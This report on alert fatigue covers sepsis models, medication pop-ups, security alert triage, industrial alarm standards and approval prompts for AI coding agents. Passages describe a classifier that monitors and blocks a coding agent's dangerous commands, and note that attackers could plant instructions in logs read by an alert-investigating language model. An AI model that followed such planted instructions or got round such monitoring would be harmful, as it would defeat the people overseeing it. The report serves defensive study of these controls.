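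The differences remained even though all four had retrained the model on their own patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is often more complex. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large referral centres, where patients tend to be more complicated and stay longer. A typical Michigan patient received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, and each extra score is another chance for a patient without sepsis to cross the threshold.

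Accuracy also varies between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the reasons, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Epic said in the statement quoted by Jercich that each health system needs to set its own thresholds for each type of user.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases can differ between hospitals even if the model's scores are perfectly calibrated, because a hospital with many ambiguous cases would need a lower one. The cost-based rule would give hospitals with the same costs and benefits the same threshold, but their sensitivity and number of alerts would still differ.

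### How Covid-19 changed the number of alerts

A threshold can also stop suiting the hospital that chose it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model as Covid-19 reached four US health systems. It used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
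|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day. The share of patients with alerts rose more consistently at larger hospitals than at smaller ones.

Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But having fewer healthy patients can explain only part of the change. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share of patients with an alert would have risen to 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day presumably came from additional seriously ill patients, including those with Covid-19, or from a change in how well the model's scores reflected the risk of sepsis.

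The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been true. Even true alerts can overwhelm staff, and hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, not for a new virus. The University of Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, as the number of patients was rising. The timing fits the nurses' complaints, although the pandemic had also increased the rest of their work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts and need a way to anticipate such surges.

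An alert budget, which keeps the number of alerts constant by raising the threshold whenever they increase, also needs regular review. In spring 2020, these hospitals would have had to drop about 410 alerts a day to stay within one, without knowing how many of those alerts were true, just as more of their patients were becoming dangerously ill. In a crisis, it may be better to add staff than to raise the threshold.

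### When somebody else gets the alerts

The people who set a threshold often do not receive the alerts. A hospital committee or a software supplier may get the blame for a missed case, while nurses lose time to false alarms. The committee or supplier then has a reason to favour sensitivity, even if the hospital as a whole would do better with fewer alerts.

Suppose the benefit of acting on one true alert equals the burden of ten needless ones. Threshold B is then the better choice, even if staff respond to every alert, because Threshold A is better only when the benefit of acting on a true alert is more than 24 times the burden of a needless one. But if the committee notices only a fifth of the burden of interruptions, it will estimate the ratio as 50 to 1 and choose Threshold A.

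The evacuation model of Rigos and colleagues lets the authority and the evacuee weigh lost time and danger differently. An authority that cares little about people's lost time will order evacuations at a lower probability of danger than those people would choose. If it ordered an evacuation regardless of what its detectors showed, the order would carry no information, and a rational person would ignore it unless the danger was already likely enough to justify leaving. People can therefore stop responding to orders without being tired or irrational.

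Security staff may have the opposite bias and prefer a threshold that is too high, because they seldom find out what a quieter rule has missed. In either case, whoever sets the threshold needs information about both the time alerts take and the cases the system misses.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

High sensitivity can still be the right choice. Designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer false alarms to misses, and under the cost-based rule this is justified when a miss could kill many people and a check takes little effort. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless check, an alert is justified at a probability of 0.01%. The system would be worth having even if almost every alert were false, provided that people kept checking.

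However bad a miss would be, Threshold A is better only if its response rate is above 75% of Threshold B's. Below that, staff treat fewer patients with the condition than under Threshold B and gain nothing in return. Similarly, as the cost of acting becomes very small compared with the possible loss, the standard threshold approaches zero, but the best threshold in the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model stays near 58%.

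Staff may keep responding to alerts when the stakes are high, and some organisations can require a response to every alert. Threshold A is most defensible under these conditions. To find out whether staff respond often enough, a hospital could randomly assign each ward a threshold and count how many patients with the condition get treated in time. Counting only how many of these patients the system flags would always favour the lower threshold.

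## Which changes reduce ignored alerts without hiding true ones?

No remedy yet has good evidence on every outcome that matters. Doctors seem to accept more advice when a pharmacist handles the alerts first. Alerts that are hard to dismiss change what doctors prescribe but can delay urgent treatment. Automated screening removes most false alerts in tests, but few tests included the people who would respond to the remaining alerts. The clearest recent gain is in checking the commands of AI coding agents, where software caught far more dangerous commands than people who were asked to approve each command.

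A good remedy should reduce the number of alerts, suppress few true ones, and improve people's response to the true ones that remain. The number of alerts is the easiest of these to measure, but a drop in it is weak evidence that the remedy works, since switching the system off would also reduce alerts.

### Removing low-value alerts

The simplest remedy is to delete alerts that rarely matter. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, describe the results of changing hospitals' alert rules as mixed. They say hospitals often struggle to justify switching off an alert because of safety concerns or pressure from patient safety groups. They also mention a 1997 plane crash attributed to alarm fatigue. Control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

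Override rates are a poor guide to which alerts to delete. The outpatient clinicians discussed earlier overrode kidney and allergy alerts about equally often, but reviewers thought most of the kidney overrides were wrong. Deleting the most frequently overridden alerts would have removed many true kidney alerts. Expert review of a sample of alerts gives better candidates for deletion, such as the electrolyte alerts that reviewers in Boston considered clinically insignificant.

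It is also uncertain how much deleting alerts improves the response to the rest. In New York and Los Angeles, clinicians who got more alerts responded to fewer of them, so sending fewer might help. But the researchers only observed these differences and did not test removing alerts.

### Changing the design or the recipient

Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts published between 2007 and 2017. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. A click on "will monitor" did not count, because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

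In the 22 studies that checked patients' records for changes made after the alert, prescribers accepted 39% of interruptive pop-ups, compared with 62% of advice that reached them in other ways (p = 0.026). Seven studies tested these other ways. In four, the alerts went to pharmacists, in two they went to prescribers by fax or post, and in one prescribers could request a check.

Hussain and colleagues concluded that routing alerts according to people's roles was the only change that appeared to increase acceptance. Ranking pop-ups by severity, adding buttons for common corrections and requiring a reason for an override had no clear benefit across the studies. However, they cite one earlier study in which ranking drug interaction alerts by severity raised compliance, so ranking may work in some hospitals.

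The review suggests that doctors accept more advice from pharmacists than from pop-ups because pharmacists are more tactful, spare doctors the details, and filter out irrelevant advice. If filtering is the main reason, doctors may accept more advice because more of it is right, and the alert burden has moved to the pharmacists. The four pharmacist studies also covered narrow topics, such as antibiotics and kidney dosing, where the advice may already have been better. Only eight of the 39 studies had experts review whether alerts or overrides were appropriate, so the review can't establish whether routing alerts through pharmacists improved the response to true ones or how many true alerts pharmacists wrongly held back.

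Some apparent improvements come from how studies measure acceptance. Three studies counted both clicks in the pop-up and later changes in the record, and one of them found 18% acceptance by clicks and 47% by record changes. A new "reduce dose" button can therefore raise the click rate just because doctors now make the correction inside the pop-up instead of a minute later. Counting record changes overstates acceptance, because some doctors would have made the change without an alert.

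### Alerts that are hard to dismiss

A hard stop blocks an order completely. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a slightly weaker version in a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Their alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

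Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part in the trial, and their orders set off 342 alerts. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the near-hard stops and 13.5% of alerts in the control group, which had the hospital's usual pharmacist intervention.

The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had delays in getting a drug they needed. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the delays harmed none of them.

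The near-hard-stop group had 194 alerts and 111 desired responses. At the control group's rate, it would have had about 26 desired responses, so the stronger alert prevented roughly 85 more reorders, or 21 for each delay. That could be worthwhile if many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but we can't tell from the main measure because it counts every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

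A hard stop also makes each false alert more harmful, so under the cost-based rule for thresholds it should appear only when the danger is very likely. Strom had picked this pair of drugs because their interaction was one of very few known to matter, yet about 300 patients a year at the hospitals receive both, sometimes for good reason. Less important interactions would be worse candidates for a hard stop. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber.

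People can also do harm by following an alert whose advice is wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, surgical infections rose, which a study measuring only compliance would have missed.

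### Teams that screen alerts

Some hospitals send alerts to a small team whose job is to check them. At Duke University Hospital, rapid response nurses monitor the Sepsis Watch model on a mobile dashboard and follow up on the patients at highest risk. Amusa and colleagues report that the hospital doubled its compliance with a three-hour sepsis treatment standard after launching the model in 2018. Interviews suggest the nurses used the dashboard heavily, but the published studies do not report how many alerts they acted on or wrongly dismissed.

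Results were very different at two Duke hospitals, where an early warning score sent alerts to ward nurses. It produced 175,357 alerts, including more than 100 in 24 hours for some patients, and the nurses ignored 86% of all alerts. Neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care fell significantly. The contrast favours a dedicated team, but the two systems also differed in their models, patients and thresholds, so the team may not explain all of it.

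A screening team still needs somebody who can act on what it finds. Duke also put patients at high risk of readmission on a worklist for case managers, who could arrange help for only about a quarter of them. In a surgical intensive care unit elsewhere, a sepsis alert let nurses page a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside together so they could start treatment. The time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours, though the study was small and had no concurrent control group.

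### Showing how likely an alert is to be true

A system can label doubtful alerts as such instead of deleting them. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the lower threshold, A, produced 2,180 alerts, of which 11% were true. A display could mark the 665 with the highest scores as "more likely" (27% true) and the other 1,515 as "less likely" (4% true).

If staff responded to each group in proportion to its share of true alerts, they would treat about 51 patients with the condition, compared with 26 if all the alerts looked the same. They would also make slightly fewer needless responses. Almost all of this gain comes from the top group. Showing only those 665 alerts would lead staff to treat 49 patients, so the other 1,515 alerts add only about two patients. Keeping them visible is worthwhile mainly if staff can glance at them without being interrupted.

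This calculation assumes that the labels are accurate and that people believe them. The chemical plant experiments support the idea that people adjust to what they are told about reliability, though the students learned how often the whole system was right, not how likely each alarm was to be true. Severity labels also differ from likelihood labels. An interaction can be deadly but very unlikely in a particular patient, and a doctor needs to know both.

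### How automated screening works

Software can also screen alerts after a detection tool has raised them. Ndichu and colleagues divide this work in a SOC into four steps:

- **Filtering** removes alerts that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them.
- **Ranking** puts the remaining alerts in order, so that analysts start with the most worrying.
- **Grouping** joins alerts that may belong to the same attack into one incident.
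- **Language-model investigation** searches logs for evidence, summarises it and may suggest a verdict.

A centre can use any of these steps alone. Filtering needs the most caution, because staff may never review an alert that was wrongly removed. Designers therefore try to remove as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of true alerts lost below a fixed limit, typically 2% in working systems.

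A May 2026 survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 87 core studies of automated screening. Only nine used real SOC alerts or took place in a working SOC, and members of the survey team wrote four of those. Another 65 used public test data, and 13 relied on simulations or other limited evidence. None of the 30 studies of grouping came from a working SOC, and only one of the 87 tested its method in more than one environment. The survey team found hardly any well-documented failures, which suggests that researchers seldom publish them.

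Some field results show large reductions in the number of alerts. DeepCASE, which has analysts label clusters of similar event sequences instead of judging each event, cut their workload by about 90%. It reportedly underestimated risk less than 0.001% of the time. That rate is less reassuring if it is a share of all events. If one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, the underestimated events could still amount to a tenth of the attack events. Another system halved the number of false alerts, but its developers did not follow it over time.

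Few studies measured how well analysts worked with the software. In a randomised trial with 149 novice analysts, Microsoft found that its Security Copilot assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. This is evidence of better decisions as well as fewer alerts. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and experienced analysts might gain less.

Filters that learn from analysts' past decisions can also learn their mistakes. If tired analysts dismissed a certain kind of true alert, the training data will label those alerts as harmless and the filter will remove similar ones. Ndichu and colleagues warn that such labels may contain the biases the software is meant to correct. The software could then make the errors caused by alert fatigue permanent, even as the number of alerts fell and the software agreed closely with analysts.

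### Ranking security alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting combines ranking with some of the logic of grouping. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account or a burst of outgoing traffic may not deserve attention alone, but all three on one computer in a day could mean that malware is stealing data. Companies that adopted the method have reported large reductions in alerts, but nobody had tested it systematically before Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

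Each alert's score was a weighted average of five signs of danger: a high-severity rule, many alerts close together on one machine, several different kinds of alert on that machine, a rare kind of alert, and irregular timing. The weights for each of eight datasets were chosen using the other seven, so the test data did not influence them.

The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. They also worked out what analysts would find if they could review only the top 10% of alerts in the two datasets where true alerts were rarest:

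| | AIT-ADS Suricata | DEDALE Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| True alerts | 44 | 51 |
| True alerts in the top 10%, by severity | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| True alerts in the top 10%, by combined score | 43 | 50 |
| PPV of the top 10%, by combined score | 5% | 27% |

This is strong evidence on two of the three outcomes. Analysts would review a tenth as many alerts and lose one true alert in each dataset, but 95% of the remaining alerts in the first dataset would still be false. Uetz and colleagues did not test analysts, so they could not measure whether people would respond better to the shorter list or trust it enough not to check the other alerts.

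The method may also do much worse in a centre that needs rankings immediately. The best version uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring, so it must wait at least half an hour. With only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above that of ranking by severity. Uetz and colleagues call the loss manageable, but on these figures it removes most of the method's advantage over severity ranking.

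The test data were easier than real life in some ways. Seven of the eight datasets came from testbeds with simulated users. The eighth recorded real everyday activity at a company, but the attack was staged. In six of the eight, at least 12% of alerts were true, compared with about 0.01% at the Illinois supercomputing centre. Attackers who know the method could also spread their steps over time to keep their scores low, although a single step often triggers several rules at once.

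Ranking is safer than filtering because low-ranked alerts remain available. Analysts can read further down the list when they have time, and investigators can return to it after an attack. When analysts are too busy to reach an alert, though, they miss it just as they would if it had been filtered out.

### Language models that investigate alerts

A language model can do some of the checking that analysts lack time for. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a workflow that begins with a summary of network logs. The model selects up to four prepared searches, can write one itself, and chooses keywords to look for in other logs. Ordinary software runs the searches. The model then summarises the evidence and labels the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of searching.

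They tested four models 100 times each on logs from an attack and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period. An alert is lost if the model calls the attack benign, and analysts save work if it correctly calls the quiet period benign:

| Model | Attack called benign | Quiet period called benign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3% | 85% |

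GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time but labelled every quiet period uncertain, so an analyst would still have to check every false alert. Claude 3 Haiku looks more useful because it closed most false alerts and never dismissed the attack. Without the log searches, none of the models identified the attack, and Gemma labelled it benign in every run. The searches therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

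Every run behind these percentages used the same attack, so a figure of 4% measures how often one model changed its verdict on one case, not how many attacks it would miss in practice. Eilertsen and colleagues also invented the alert, whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". They chose small, cheap models, and the best current ones are much more capable. But an attacker could still plant instructions in the logs that a better model reads, a risk that Ndichu and colleagues list among the urgent problems for such tools.

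### Using clinical notes to filter sepsis alerts

The developers of COMPOSER, the sepsis model used in San Diego, have added a language model to reduce its false alerts. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined system, COMPOSER-LLM. If COMPOSER's risk score is above 0.75, the system raises an alert as usual. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms, and a separate calculation uses them to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure. The system then alerts only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

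They compared it with COMPOSER alone, first on past patients and then on live data from two emergency departments:

| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, past patients | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| PPV, past patients | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Sensitivity, live data | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV, live data | 25.1% | 58.2% |

False alarms per patient-hour fell by about three-quarters in both tests, with almost no loss of sensitivity. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the remaining false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some of these alerts could still have been useful.

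The PPV is probably too high, because true and false alerts followed different counting rules. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as true if sepsis was among the top five conditions listed. An alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was listed first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the system could therefore raise an alert in practice that was not counted as false.

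The sensitivity figures also leave out anyone with sepsis whose COMPOSER score never exceeded 0.5, because the study included only patients who had scored above that. Equal sensitivity also doesn't mean that both systems caught the same patients. COMPOSER alone used a threshold of 0.6, so the new system can catch some patients with lower scores while dropping others whom COMPOSER alone would have flagged. Alerts for patients in the uncertain range may also have to wait until somebody has written a note.

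The live test ran silently, so no nurse saw an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues have good evidence that notes can help separate sepsis from similar conditions, but none yet that nurses respond better or that patients fare better. How they used the language model also mattered. When they simply asked it whether a patient in the uncertain range had sepsis, sensitivity fell to 34.4%, a drop that would have lost more than half of the true alerts COMPOSER produced on its own.

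### How a filter can move missed cases out of sight

If a filter or an exclusion in a detection rule removes a true alert, no human mistake is logged for it, so missed cases can seem rarer than they are.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 alerts, 100 of them true, and staff act on half of the true ones. A filter removes 9,000 alerts, including ten true ones. With less to read, staff now act on 80% of the true alerts they see:

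| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff see | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| True alerts staff act on | 50 | 72 |
| True alerts staff dismiss | 50 | 18 |
| True alerts nobody sees | 0 | 10 |
| Miss rate according to staff records | 50% | 20% |
| Actual miss rate | 50% | 28% |

This filter is worth having, although staff records make it look better than it is. For catching cases, it would stop being worthwhile if staff acted on fewer than 50 of the 90 remaining true alerts (56%). If they still acted on only 50%, they would catch 45 cases, while their records would still show a 50% miss rate.

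To find the lost alerts, somebody has to examine what the filter removed. That takes a lot of work, because only one in 900 removed alerts is true in this example. A random sample of 900 would contain no true alerts more than a third of the time. Reviewers would probably find more by checking alerts that the filter narrowly removed, or by starting from confirmed cases of sepsis or intrusion and checking whether the filter removed their alerts. A filter also needs regular review, because patients, networks and attackers change.

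Proving in advance that a filter meets a 2% limit is just as hard. Even if the filter lost no true alerts in a test, the test would need to include about 150 independent true alerts to show with 95% confidence that the real loss is below 2%. At the Illinois centre, nearly all the true alerts that researchers classified came from one attack. A filter that wrongly removed one of them might have removed them all, so together they count as little more than one independent alert. A filter with a low average loss could also still miss a whole attack, such as the cryptocurrency mining attack that only one alert revealed.

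### When most of the remaining alerts are true

A successful filter raises PPV, and people may then check less. In the chemical plant experiment, students who could check alarms made wrong decisions on 2% of them when the PPV was 0.1. When it was 0.7, they often skipped the check and made wrong decisions on 18%.

If hospital staff behaved the same way, a filter might save a lot of work without reducing mistakes. At a PPV of 0.1, 90 true alerts come with 810 false ones, and a 2% error rate across all 900 alerts gives 18 wrong decisions. At a PPV of 0.7, the same 90 come with only 39 false ones, but an 18% error rate gives 23 wrong decisions. The kind of mistake would also change, since people who obey alerts without checking would treat healthy patients or disconnect computers that nobody has attacked.

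COMPOSER-LLM's reported PPV of 53–58% means that more than half of its alerts were true, so a nurse might come to trust them enough to call for antibiotics without examining the patient closely. Staff may also start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is safe, even though the system missed more than a quarter of the sepsis cases in its own tests. A trial of such a filter should therefore count needless treatments and cases that staff failed to notice when there was no alert, as well as responses to alerts.

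### Approval prompts for AI coding agents

Software developers face a similar problem with AI agents that write and run code. The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Each prompt works like an interruptive alert for an action that might be dangerous, but most of the actions are routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

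According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Like a high override rate in a hospital, that figure alone can't establish fatigue. A better test is whether people approve commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test, and the website Hyrax gives the figures. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is closer to direct evidence of fatigue than most of the hospital studies provide, because it shows a decline in responses to true cases. Software judging the same commands did equally well throughout, which suggests that the later ones were not simply harder to recognise. Growing trust in the agent could still explain part of the fall.

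That software is a classifier that Anthropic built to replace most of the prompts. In auto mode, it evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The user gets a prompt if the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks. In the test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several of its plans, though customers on its Enterprise plan still had to choose it.

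On these figures, auto mode reduces both interruptions and missed dangerous commands. Misses fell from 910 to 116, but with auto mode those 116 commands would run without human review. If people were as likely to catch these commands as any others, they would have blocked about 16, far fewer than the hundreds of extra commands the classifier caught.

The harm from false blocks is less clear. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may occasionally block harmless actions and may allow risky ones when the user's intention is ambiguous. Anthropic also reports that customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Those customers chose to use it, so they may have been more productive already, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure safety.

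Asking people for one decision about a whole plan could use their attention better than asking for 50 decisions about single commands. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual commands. However, users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger.

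Another option is to run the agent in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the computer and network. This can limit the damage from a harmful command even if neither the user nor the classifier recognises it. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. When it launched auto mode, it still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

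## What do safety standards say about too many alerts?

Standards for refineries and chemical plants set a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes during normal operation. They also require every alarm to have a defined response. The main standards for medical devices set no target rate, but they require manufacturers to check whether a safety measure creates new risks, as an alert does when it wears people out. The plant targets are a poor guide for AI flagging systems, but the rule about defined responses applies well to them.

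### What an alarm flood did at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read each alarm, work out its cause and correct the fault.

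*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the regulator HSE, lists too many alarms as one of several failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to think, but the valve reading would still have been false.

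This overload happened within a few hours, unlike the slow decline in response that researchers have looked for in hospitals. The alarms may also have been correct, because one fault in a plant can push dozens of measurements out of range and set off a valid alarm for each. A system with a high PPV can therefore still overwhelm people when something goes wrong.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

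The best-known guide to industrial alarms is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed in 2009 with a US standard, ISA-18.2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted into an international one, IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their benchmarks together:

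| Measure for one operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The average target is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before handling the next alarm. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most that is manageable over the long term under the standards, and says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. The targets don't come from an experiment that measured the rate at which operators begin to miss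 alarms.

Many plants did not meet the targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one or two. The remaining 40% or so exceeded the manageable level even in normal operation.

EEMUA's *Alarm Flood/Alarm Overload* defines an alarm flood as a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's definition, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The final alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the rate at which a flood starts.

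Plants need separate measures for floods because floods may not show up in averages. A console with 144 alarms in a day averages one every ten minutes, even if all 144 arrive within an hour. The limit of ten is also generous, since according to another article in Chemical Engineering, an operator can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

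These numbers are mostly advice. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current edition of IEC 62682, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and its performance metrics are recommendations. A plant that misses a target has reason to investigate but is not automatically in breach. The 2022 edition made only minor technical changes. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, released in late 2024, aligned its terms with the standards and added material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

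### Each alarm has to justify itself

Plants reduce alarms mainly through rationalisation, a review in which a team examines each existing or proposed alarm and records why it should exist. The team has to identify a cause, the consequence if nobody acts, and an action the operator has enough time to take. For example, a stuck inlet valve might trigger a tank's high-level alarm, and the tank will overflow unless the operator closes a second valve. If closing it takes five minutes and the tank overflows three minutes after the alarm, the team has to lower the alarm setting or install an automatic shut-off.

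An alarm fails the review if it doesn't require the operator to act. ISA-18.2, as quoted by Siemens, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response". Information that is useful but needs no response can go in a log or on a screen. The contents of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) separate alerts, events and prompts from alarms for this reason. Most of what this report calls alerts would have to qualify as alarms, because they interrupt someone and require a decision.

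Reviewing every alarm is a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with tolerable alarm systems start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If the metrics stay poor, the plant should review the whole list. The plant can also apply proposed changes to the past month's alarm records to estimate how many alarms the changes would have removed. This predicts the burden on operators, but not how they would respond to the remaining alarms.

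The review also sets a priority for each alarm. The benchmark is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high, because a label that most alarms share doesn't help an operator decide where to start. If far more than 5% of alarms are high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities badly.

Operators can temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which is called shelving. Shelving normally has a time limit, and HSE's *Control systems* calls for controls that reactivate the alarm when it becomes relevant again. Security teams could use the same safeguard. Most of the exclusions in the public collection of Sigma detection rules were still in place after three years, and expiry dates would at least force somebody to review them.

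### How much safety can a plant credit to an operator's response?

Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without safeguards and how much each safeguard reduces that frequency. If an accident would happen once in 100 years and a safeguard works nine times out of ten, the safeguard reduces the frequency to once in 1,000 years. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.1, and its risk reduction factor is ten.

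HSE's guidance assumes that an operator responding to an alarm fails to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and with regular monitoring, the figure may be as low as one in 100, but no lower.

A plant that wants credit for more than a factor of ten has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the standard IEC 61511 to such cases, and EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* specifies that the probability of failure below 0.1 has to include the operator's action. The EEMUA guidance that HSE summarises adds several conditions:

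- The alarm must be independent of the ordinary control system, unless that system has also been built to the safety standard.
- It must look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active.
- The operator must have training and a written procedure that is simple, obvious and always the same.
- The plant must state and verify the workload and performance it is claiming for the operator.

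The last condition makes alarm burden part of the safety calculation. A plant can't claim a 90% response rate for one alarm while ignoring the hundreds of others that operators also have to handle.

Even a tenfold reduction in risk is easy to overclaim. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (2017), in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*, divide the operator's response into detecting, diagnosing and correcting the problem, and any of these steps can fail. The sensor and alarm can also fail. If they fail on 2% of demands and the operator fails on 10% of the rest, the combination fails on 11.8% of demands, which reduces risk by a factor of about 8.5. Stauffer and colleagues write that a poor safeguard may fail up to 50% of the time, and at that rate they would give it no credit as an independent layer of protection. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, also questions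 whether plants do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time.

Hospital alerts would often fail this test. By the earlier estimate, intensive-care staff in Boston overrode at least 59% of the relevant medication alerts. Even if every accepted alert prevented harm, the risk reduction factor would be at most 1.7. Learned models also miss dangerous cases. If a model flags 60% of them, staff get no alert for the other 40%.

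### Why medical device standards rank warnings last

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider risk controls in a fixed order. They first try to make the design inherently safe. If that is not practicable, they add protective measures, such as an automatic cut-off. The last option is information for safety, which includes written warnings and, where appropriate, training. A warning leaves the danger in place and works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and acts.

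For a drug-ordering system, the safest option might be to remove a dangerous default dose from the menu. A block on doses above a limit would be a protective measure, and a sentence in the manual would be information for safety. A pop-up is harder to classify. Guidance in an earlier edition of the standard counted alarms as protective measures, which puts them above labels and manuals. But a pop-up protects the patient only if the doctor responds, which is also the main weakness of a written warning.

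The order alone would only discourage manufacturers from relying on alerts, but another requirement is directly relevant to how many they use. After choosing a risk control, the manufacturer has to review whether it introduces new hazards and whether it changes the risks already identified. An alert can introduce new hazards because it takes time away from other patients, and a false one can lead to needless treatment. It can also change existing risks by making the alerts that staff already receive less effective.

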